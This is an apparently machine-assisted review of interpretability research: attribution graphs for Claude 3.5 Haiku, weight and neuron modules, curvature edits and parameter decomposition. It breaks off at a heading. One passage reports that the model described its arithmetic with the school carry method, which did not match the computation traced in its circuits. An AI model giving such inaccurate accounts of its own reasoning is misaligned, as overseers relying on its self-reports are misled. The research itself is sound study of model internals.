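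Some of these tests are easy to pass. Because attention stays frozen, one latent's direct effect on another follows from the same weights that produced the edge, so the effect is almost certain to appear. Changes further along the path and in the output are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also tend to choose the layer that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push latents well below zero before the answer changes. In a broader, less selective check on 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and found that the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects on later latents. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

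### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can check a latent on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each latent was active. A latent that depends on the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits appears as a grid.

The graph for 36 + 59 shows parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a latent for that combination, which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". Another path works out the last digit. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" latent, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". These paths then combine to pick out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

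Ameisen and colleagues call the latents in the middle, such as "6 + 9", lookup-table latents, and explain why the model needs something like them. Before the threshold, a latent's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, f(x) + g(y). Suppose a latent for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for those two cases total f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3), which is also the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both inputs in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too, so the latent is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. Because no latent can detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers, the model needs an intermediate step.

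The interventions mostly agree with the graph. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 or a final 9 shut down the last-digit path and left most of the size path intact, including the latents for a sum near 92. Suppressing the latents for the approximate sizes did the opposite. With the final 6 suppressed, the model answered 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. The evidence that the two paths are largely separate is much stronger than the evidence for any detailed account of how they combine.

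Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had found the answer. Its output described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same latents as the graph for the short prompt, so the model's explanation did not describe the computation they had traced.

Researchers found that the "6 + 9" latent was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced this latent with one for "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

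### Explaining where attention heads look

Freezing attention hides part of the computation, which for some prompts is the important part. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model picked that option, because the model made the choice by attending to that letter. They justify freezing attention on the grounds that it splits a hard problem into two easier ones, explaining what information the attention heads move and explaining why they attend where they do.

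Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took up the second problem. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying the current token's vector x_q, a matrix W_QK and the earlier token's vector x_k. If SAEs describe the two vectors as sums of latents with values aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ, the score also becomes a sum, with one term for each pair:

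x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

In the multiple-choice example, the largest terms involved a "correct answer" latent on the tokens of option B. The heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the prompt required a choice between options.

Kamath and colleagues tested the method on another prompt that the original graphs had failed to explain: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the latents for aunt and uncle names, only in the scoring step of a selected 3 to 10 per cent of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

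This extension has its own drawbacks. Two tokens with 200 active latents each give 40,000 pairs of latents for every head. A score also doesn't determine attention by itself, because attention depends on the other tokens' scores too, and the method can't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other tokens. To track which head carries each connection, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs at every layer, so effects through MLP layers are no longer linear. They could explain how the model used the "correct answer" latent, but error nodes hid much of how it had worked out that 1945 was correct.

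Other researchers replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with thousands of simpler heads. Only a few heads are active at a time, and each writes in a single direction. Many of Lorsa's parameters were dead at first, but *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that initializing its heads in the directions the original heads use sharply reduced the number of dead ones. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined interpretable attention with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, and the platform's developers have redrawn the Dallas graph this way.

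*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, without needing a dictionary. It also measures how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained.

### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes remain the most visible gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, with 235 active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is still 21.7 per cent. The gap is worst on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled words and capitals, the model refused, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

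They reply that an error node at least shows where an explanation is incomplete, and that larger dictionaries reduce the problem. They measure completeness with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that never passes through an error node, while the completeness score gives partial credit for each step. On a sample prompt, the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and separate transcoders had 0.37, but their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement scores. If latents supply 80 per cent of the input at each step, a two-step path avoids error nodes 64 per cent of the time, and a four-step path 41 per cent.

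The scores also depend slightly on how a transcoder divides its active latents among the layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. The best shares a single budget among all the layers, so some layers can use more latents than others. With the same budget of 360 latents per token, it scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a design that applies TopK to each layer separately. A related design, which had only 289 active latents, had the lowest completeness of the four.

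Both scores are calculated with the errors added back in. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a replacement model should explain behaviour on its own. In its tests, transcoders imitated individual layers about as well as simplified versions of the model's own neurons did, but a model made of transcoders gave predictions much further from the original's than a model made of the simplified neurons. Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that neurons can serve as the nodes of an attribution graph, and other researchers have built circuits from neurons or from pieces of the weights.

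A graph normally includes only active latents, but a latent's inactivity can also affect the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing about the suppressed latents. Ameisen and colleagues find these by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but the method requires a hypothesis about what to compare.

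Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers defend these cases as existence proofs, because one well-tested example is enough to show that a model can reason through an intermediate step. But it doesn't show how often the model does so, and someone checking a model for dangerous reasoning would need to know about the other three quarters. Other groups can now run their own checks with the tools for open models that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026)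 applies it to a Gemma 3 model that also processes images.

Finally, each graph describes a single prompt. Transcoders partly overcome this limit because part of every edge stays the same across prompts. *Circuit Insights* (2025), following earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues, expresses the effect of one latent on another as an input-dependent activation times a fixed connection. For a CLT, the fixed connection is the dot product of the source latent's total output before the target's layer and the direction the target reads. In principle, these connections form a wiring diagram for the whole replacement model.

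Millions of latents share one residual stream, so many pairs have strong connections even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by giving more weight to pairs that are often active at the same time, but this can hide cases where one latent matters because it keeps another inactive. They had more success when they limited the diagram to latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed latents for numbers ending in 5. Outside narrow domains like this one, they found the fixed connections mostly hard to interpret.

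## Modules for mathematics, language and factual knowledge

Some researchers think that a model's knowledge falls into modules as broad as mathematics, grammar or geography, as well as into smaller features and pathways. The human brain gives them a reason to expect this. As AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues point out in *The LLM Language Network* (2025), people with damage confined to the brain's language areas have serious trouble with language but can often still do arithmetic and work out what other people believe.

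The strength of the evidence for such modules depends heavily on whether the researcher or the method chooses the domains. A researcher who picks mathematics in advance and looks for the weights that matter most to it will find some, because some weights have to rank highest. Deleting those weights can show that the model's mathematics depends on them, but not that mathematics is one of the units the model itself is divided into, since the same search would also return weights for cookery or chess. Evidence for such a division has to come from a method that finds the domains without being given a list of them.

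### Weights for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, picked their domain in advance. Their method, MathNeuro, gives every weight in the attention and MLP layers a score for a set of N texts:

S_ij = Σ_k |W_ij| · ‖X_jᵏ‖

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to neuron i, and ‖X_jᵏ‖ is the overall size of input j across the tokens of text k. A small weight can therefore score highly if its input is large. The method scores the weights on mathematics problems and again on ordinary text, then keeps only those that rank in the top K per cent of their layer for mathematics but not for ordinary text.

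The table shows four invented weights, with K set to 50 per cent and one text of each kind.

| Weight | Size of weight | Input on maths | Input on reading | Maths score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Weights A and B make the mathematics list, and A and C make the reading list, so only B counts as specific to mathematics. A matters more to mathematics than B does, but the method leaves it unchanged because it also matters to reading. The cut-off is also abrupt, since B would still count as specific to mathematics if its reading score were 3.9, just below C's.

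Christ and colleagues deleted the selected weights, by setting them to zero, in five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the models on 200 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension (RACE) and general knowledge (MMLU). In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the selected weights made up 1.84 per cent of all parameters when RACE supplied the ordinary text and 1.51 per cent when MMLU did. Deleting them removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the word problems. Reading and general knowledge scores fell only about as much as they did after deleting the same number of random weights. The paper plots these accuracies without giving exact scores. The other four models behaved similarly. When the researchers skipped the subtraction and deleted every top-scoring weight for mathematics, the models lost their other abilities too, so the two lists must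 overlap considerably.

The researchers also strengthened the selected weights, multiplying them by 1.1 in the smaller models and 1.01 in the largest. Accuracy on the 200 word problems rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 6 to 12 more correct answers. I find this gain less convincing because they tried several multipliers and eight values of K and reported the best result, which tends to inflate small gains. The effect of deleting the weights is far too large to be explained this way.

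With 100 or more sample texts, about 95 per cent of the selected weights stayed the same whichever samples the researchers drew. Deleting weights chosen with GSM8K also destroyed performance on two other sets of mathematics questions, MATH and MathQA, but mostly had little effect on tests of common sense. However, the GSM8K word problems require a long written solution, and none of the tests outside mathematics does. After the deletion, the 1-billion-parameter model could no longer write a coherent chain of steps, so part of the damage may be to step-by-step writing in general. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because performance also fell on MathQA, which is multiple choice.

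Christ and colleagues found these weights spread roughly evenly through the model's layers, so if the weights form a module, it has no particular location.

### Units for language

AlKhamissi and colleagues also chose their domain in advance, but they took the selection procedure from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity while the person reads sentences with its activity while the person reads strings of non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same material, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded each coordinate of the residual stream after each block as a separate unit, which gives 131,072 units in a Llama model with 32 blocks and 4,096 dimensions. They ranked the units by t-value, the difference between a unit's average activation on sentences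 and on non-words divided by the uncertainty in that difference. The top-ranked units are the model's "language network".

The researchers then set some of these units to zero in ten models and ran three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. Removing the top 0.125 per cent, about 164 units in the Llama model, lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. Removing 1 per cent visibly damaged the generated text. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still finished the sentence correctly when random units were removed instead.

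The selected units also responded to new material much as human language areas do. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences made of invented words, and only weakly to equations and computer code. They predicted recordings from human language areas better than random units did, but only when the researchers used a very small share of the units. At 1 per cent, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

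The comparison with the brain fails on the point most important to modularity, which is whether other abilities survive the loss of language. A person can lose language and still do arithmetic, but a language model without these units can't do any task presented in words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, and every task it receives is in words. The units may handle language specifically, with everything else depending on them, or they may be so important to the model in general that removing them impairs everything. Comparing them with random units doesn't distinguish these explanations, because random units may matter less to the model in general. However, removing the language units impaired judgments of grammar and sentiment much more than performance on two tests of inference, which is some evidence that the units handle language specifically.

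The same procedure worked less well for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, the researchers compared hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with easy ones, such as 7 + 15. They removed the top 1 per cent of units and tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern, in which removing these units lowered scores more than removing random ones did, with the largest drop on difficult questions. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps, and found specialised units in four of ten models.

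Llama 3.1 8B was among the models in which the reasoning units made little difference, yet MathNeuro found weights in the same model whose removal destroyed its ability to do mathematics. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The reasoning units came from comparing hard sums with easy ones, which cancels out whatever the model uses for both. MathNeuro compared word problems with reading passages, so the machinery common to hard and easy sums was not cancelled out. What a module contains therefore depends on which contrast the researcher chooses.

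### Grouping neurons without labels

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to let the domains emerge. They recorded the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a varied set of instructions. For each neuron and each text, they computed an average activation strength A_ij, after rescaling the neurons so that naturally loud ones didn't dominate. Their method then sorts neurons and texts at the same time into K modules, each consisting of a group of neurons U_k and a group of texts S_k. It looks for the sorting that maximises L = ξ × B, where

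ξ = (sum of A_ij over all neuron–text pairs in the same module) / (number of such pairs)

B = K / Σ_k 1/(|U_k| |S_k|)

The first quantity is high when neurons are strongly active on the texts in their own module. The second is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which prevents one module from absorbing nearly everything. The algorithm, IterD, starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

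In an example with four neurons and four texts, two neurons have a strength of 1 on two mathematics texts and 0.2 on two poems, and the other two do the reverse. The correct grouping gives ξ = 1 and B = 4, so L = 4. If one poetry neuron is placed in the mathematics module, ξ falls to 0.8, B to 3 and L to 2.4, so the algorithm moves the neuron back.

The score alone can't show that the model has modules. In the same example, any even split would also score 4 if all four neurons were equally active on all four texts, at a strength of 1. The method also assumes that modules don't overlap. It always returns K modules, because the researchers set K beforehand, and it puts every neuron in exactly one of them, even a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue and Korean.

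Yu and colleagues' better test uses the texts' categories, which the method didn't have. The seven categories included coding, mathematics, translation and writing. For each text, the researchers averaged the activity of each module's neurons and trained a simple classifier to predict the category from those averages. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. But the best of the standard clustering methods reached 79.1 per cent. Many different ways of grouping neurons evidently carry information about a text's subject, so a high score is weak support for this particular grouping.

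The researchers divided the 3-billion-parameter model into five modules and named them using language-model summaries of the texts that most activated each one. The modules were role-playing, information retrieval, non-English text, writing, and mathematics together with code. With 10 modules, there was one for algorithmic programming, which split into narrower modules, such as debugging and systems programming, when the number was raised to 20. Neurons for information retrieval were mostly in early layers, while those for mathematics and code extended into deeper layers.

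The researchers didn't direct the method to look for these subjects, so the result is better evidence of an internal division than a search for mathematics weights would be. The evidence is still limited, because they balanced the texts across the seven categories beforehand, and a different mixture might have produced different modules. They also didn't ablate any module, so the groups show which neurons are active on which texts but not whether the model needs them there. The brain in the paper's opening illustration is only an analogy, and the study uses no brain data.

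### Grouping features that are active together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) group SAE latents, whereas Yu and colleagues group neurons. They test these SAE groups by intervention, and are motivated partly by the hand-grouping that Anthropic's attribution graphs require. They run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by a few examples, through Gemma 2 2B with an SAE at every layer. At each layer they take the five most active latents on each token. They link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9. They then discard latents that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text and treat each remaining connected cluster as a component.

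These links take much less computation than the edges of an attribution graph, but they are less informative. Two latents that are active on the same single token of the prompt, and on no other, have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. A cluster for China could therefore start out as a list of everything active on the word "China", and only the interventions can show that it affects the model's output.

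When Deng and colleagues ablated the China component, the model's top answer changed from "Beijing", at 97 per cent, to "Madrid", at 39 per cent, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". These answers were still capitals, but of other countries. When they ablated the component for capital cities instead, the probability of "Beijing" fell to about 6 per cent, and "China" became one of the most likely continuations.

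They then replaced one component with another, by ablating the one that matched the prompt and amplifying a different one. When they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's language, the model answered "English". They also replaced the relation (for example, language with currency), and the country and relation together. They ran these tests on ten countries with three facts each, eleven words with translations into three languages, and eight verbs with five transformations, such as past tense or capitalisation. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model gave the answer that matched the new components.

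| What the researchers replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (country, word or verb) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (fact, language or transformation) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The country results are strong because the model combined two separately chosen components to give an answer that neither the question nor either component alone would produce. Using only the single most influential latent for each concept and relation lowered the three country figures to 83, 83 and 75 per cent, so the groups capture something that individual latents miss. The verb results are much weaker. Attempts to switch the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations, and that a request for a synonym has no single right answer for a component to promote.

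Ablating the verb components harmed other tasks much more than ablating the country components did. The intact model answered everything correctly. It still scored 100 per cent on verbs and 93 per cent on translation without the country components, but only 73 per cent on country facts and 64 per cent on translation without the verb components.

Concept components usually start earlier in the model than relation components. Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, as do all those for words and verbs. Some, including China's, run through nearly the whole model, while Nigeria's is mostly in the early and middle layers. Most relation components occupy only the last quarter to half of the layers. An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), tested only countries and reported that later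 latents within a relation component tend to have stronger effects. The 2026 version ran wider tests and found the opposite for translation languages and capitalisation.

The method finds the clusters automatically, but the researchers supplied the division into concepts and relations. They wrote every prompt as a concept paired with a relation, then chose by hand which clusters represented each one. For translation and verbs, they had to merge several clusters. The experiments are good evidence that Gemma handles a country and the question about it in partly separate places, but they provide little evidence about whether the model has a larger module for geography or for facts in general.

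### Separating weights by loss curvature

Merullo and colleagues sort a model's weights by how widely the model uses them, with no reference to subjects. They present the method in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Near the end of training the loss is almost level, so a small step of size ε in a direction v changes it by approximately

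ΔL ≈ ½ ε² vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and vᵀHv is the curvature in that direction.

Suppose the training data consist of 100 texts. Direction 1 supports a skill that all of them use, and each text has a curvature of 1 along it. Direction 2 stores one memorised text, which has a curvature of 20 along it, while the other 99 have none. Direction 2 is much sharper than direction 1 for the memorised text, but its average curvature over all the texts is only 0.2, compared with 1 for direction 1. A step of size 1 along direction 2 raises the memorised text's loss by 10 but the average loss by only 0.1. Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised text without much harming shared skills, even if nobody has identified which texts are memorised.

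Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, because a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million weights and its H would have some 280 trillion entries. The standard shortcut, K-FAC, uses two small matrices, one describing the inputs a layer receives and one describing how strongly the loss responds to the layer's outputs. Each component of the weight matrix pairs an input direction with an output direction. Its curvature is approximately the average strength of the input along the first direction multiplied by the average strength of the loss's response along the second. An input that is large on a few tokens and absent from the rest has a low average, so narrowly used components rank near the bottom.

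In one example, when given a fragment of website text about saving an item to read later, the original model continued with stock wording, "item has been saved to read later from any device". After the K-FAC edit, the model wrote a different but readable continuation. Another method for removing memorised text left the model repeating the word "measure".

On broader tests, the edited model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory, but largely kept its performance on logical reasoning and on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to how specialised the weights are. A fact about one person is useful on very few texts, so the weights that store it have low average curvature, even if the model never memorised a particular sentence containing it. Arithmetic seems to depend on similarly narrow directions, which would fit the lookup-table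 latents that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reasoning uses directions that many kinds of text share. Performance fell most on the tasks that most strongly activated the deleted components, which supports this explanation.

A simpler explanation for part of the damage to arithmetic is that one wrong digit makes an answer wrong, whereas a slightly altered sentence may still be fine. In one sample, the original model continued a list of numbers with 008, 018 and 028, and the edited model wrote 008, 019 and 029. An edit with directions ranked by singular values instead of curvature caused a similar error, so at least some of these errors may come from changing the weights at all, however the directions are ranked.

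Of the methods in this section, curvature gives researchers the least control over the boundary because its ranking uses no subject labels, although people still chose the tasks that revealed its effects. The boundary it finds splits mathematics. A school word problem needs both reasoning, which mostly survives the edit, and arithmetic, which doesn't, so the weights MathNeuro selects for "mathematics" may belong to more than one kind of mechanism.

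## Splitting the weights into components

Merullo and colleagues' curvature ranking separates widely used directions in the weights from narrowly used ones, but it doesn't show what any single direction does. Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights into mechanisms, each a small part of the weights that does one job. Its proponents object that an SAE leaves out the computation the weights perform, and that a transcoder replaces that computation with a much wider network, which may reach the same results in a way the original model couldn't.

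Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the newest method, gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. For a prompt that needs neither fact, researchers should be able to remove both from the weights without changing the prediction. If they found where the weights store a fact, they could also edit it there. Latents are less useful for this because they don't correspond to particular weights. In an earlier post, Goodfire also complained that SAEs don't explain why features are arranged as they are in activation space, and that, because of feature splitting, larger SAEs don't converge on a single set of features.

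Bushnaq and colleagues add that parameter decomposition assumes less about the form of the computation. Any selection of the parts is still a possible set of weights for the original architecture, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement architecture that may not suit the model. The method still assumes that each input needs only a few mechanisms and that the mechanisms add together.

### From attributions to random removal

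Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and splits it into components, which are vectors of the same length. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any input, and each should be as simple as possible. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds together the k components with the largest estimates, runs the model again with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty encourages each component to consist of low-rank matrices, which have a simpler structure. APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that stores features in superposition and one that spreads a computation over several layers.

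*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three defects that made APD impractical for larger networks. The most obvious is memory use, because every component is as large as the model. Splitting a model with 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. Second, researchers had to choose k in advance, though they rarely know how many mechanisms an input needs. Third, APD found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings.

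The remaining defect is that gradients often predict the effect of removing a component poorly. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one component and a total of −2 from the others, so its output is 1. The slope there is 1, so the gradient predicts that removing the component will lower the output by 3. The output actually drops by only 1, because it can't go below zero.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, addresses all three. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each the product of two vectors, UVᵀ. A subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V and multiplies U by the result. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 entries, a subcomponent needs 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. In place of k and the gradient estimates, SPD trains small networks to predict how far each subcomponent can be removed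 on each input, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts. It recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones on which APD had failed in practice.

Random removal was too easy a test for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions this way, an optimiser could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal made the model's output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because "APD" was already in use), includes these worst cases in training. It also penalises subcomponents that combine unrelated functions.

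Local loss landscape decomposition is a related method. For each input, it computes the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It then looks for a set of low-rank directions in the weights, a few of which are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. The gradients describe how small changes to the weights would affect the output, whereas SPD and VPD also test what happens when a component is removed.

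### Importance and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

The remainder Δ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, so the subcomponents plus Δ always equal the matrix exactly. A penalty on the squares of Δ's entries keeps it small. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

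A separate network then estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token. If g is 0, researchers should be able to remove all or part of the subcomponent at that token without changing the model's output, and if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

In SPD, each subcomponent had its own tiny network, whose only input was a number measuring how strongly that subcomponent responded. VPD instead uses a single eight-layer transformer that receives all the model's activations, including those at later tokens. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. Because it is no easier to understand than that model, its estimates need an independent check.

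The check is to change the subcomponents and run the model. VPD multiplies each one by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.25 and r is 0.4, the mask is 0.55. The masked subcomponents add up to a new weight matrix, and VPD measures how far the new next-token probabilities diverge from the original ones. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to make this divergence small, both when r is random and when an optimiser has chosen r to make the divergence as large as possible.

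Setting every g to 1 would pass this test perfectly, because nothing would change. VPD therefore adds a minimality penalty, the sum of |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, which makes the early stages easier to optimise. At p = 0.4 it adds 0.40, so training pushes small values to zero unless they improve the test result enough to offset the penalty.

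### Subcomponents that cancel

A two-by-two matrix shows why the masks have to cover every combination. Let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and suppose the only inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The correct outputs are (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Suppose W is split into four subcomponents, A, B, C and D, where A and B add up to W and D is the negative of C. All four then add up to W as well.

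| Subcomponent | Reads (V) | Writes (U) | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) and (0, 2) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| D | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) and (−1, −1) |

When W is split into A and B alone, B outputs zero on the input (1, 0), so its mask can take any value and its importance is 0, while A must be kept. The three inputs need one, one and two subcomponents, a total of four. If W were split by rows instead, into one matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) and another with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), the total would be five. Both splits add up to W exactly, but the minimality penalty is lower for A and B.

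Suppose we add C and D, and VPD only checked the effect of removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once. C alone gives the right answer for (1, 1), so each input would need just one subcomponent, for a total of three across the three inputs. D would never be needed. This looks better than using A and B, but C is a memorised answer for one input and has nothing to do with how W treats the other two. D is there only to make the subcomponents sum to W.

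| Input | Needed, with A and B only | Needed, with all four, if the rest go together | Needed, with all four, if the rest can go in any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | A | A, C, D |
| (0, 1) | B | B | B, C, D |
| (1, 1) | A, B | C | A, B, C, D |

Under the stricter test, C and D must both have an importance of 1, because removing either one alone changes the output. On the input (1, 0), removing both leaves the output correct at (1, 0), but removing only D changes it to (2, 1), and removing only C changes it to (0, −1). The total rises to ten, so training gets a better result by eliminating C and D.

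In the same example, adversarial masks expose a larger error than random masks typically do. If only A is marked as needed on (1, 0), random masks for C and D give an average squared error of one third, because C and D usually cancel in part, while the worst masks give a squared error of 2. In a model with thousands of subcomponents, random masks may almost never come near the worst case.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick on a larger scale. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, each giving the right output for that text, and then add one more to cancel the rest. The result would match the model's output exactly whenever all the unneeded components were removed, but it would be a lookup table built without examining the model's weights. The stricter test rules this out. It also means that if one set of components explains the model's output on one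 text and a second set explains its output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Researchers could then combine explanations of single texts into an account of a whole behaviour.

An unlimited search for bad masks would be too strict, though. Suppose 100 idle subcomponents each add noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels, but masks that keep only the positive half would shift the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues want to ignore chance noise like this and find flaws that recur across many inputs, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same values of r for every text in a batch. They don't have a satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough.

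### One job for each subcomponent

A rank-one matrix can still have two unrelated functions. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents that seemed to do one thing when the activation pointed along V and another when it pointed the opposite way. The minimality penalty doesn't favor splitting these subcomponents, because one needed on 16 tokens receives the same total penalty as two needed on eight tokens each.

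VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty, which is proportional to

Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c)

where n_c is the sum of |g|ᵖ for subcomponent c over all the tokens in a batch. If importance is always 0 or 1, this is just the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. One subcomponent needed on 16 tokens costs 16 × log₂ 17, or about 65, while two needed on eight tokens each cost about 51 together. Splitting now pays, provided that the two jobs occur on different tokens. If both jobs occur on all 16, splitting doubles the cost.

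The complete loss is a weighted sum:

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_minimality + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_Δ

The two divergence terms have equal weight. The weight on minimality needs the most care, because too high a value stops the decomposition from reproducing the model, and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active at once.

### Ten thousand working subcomponents

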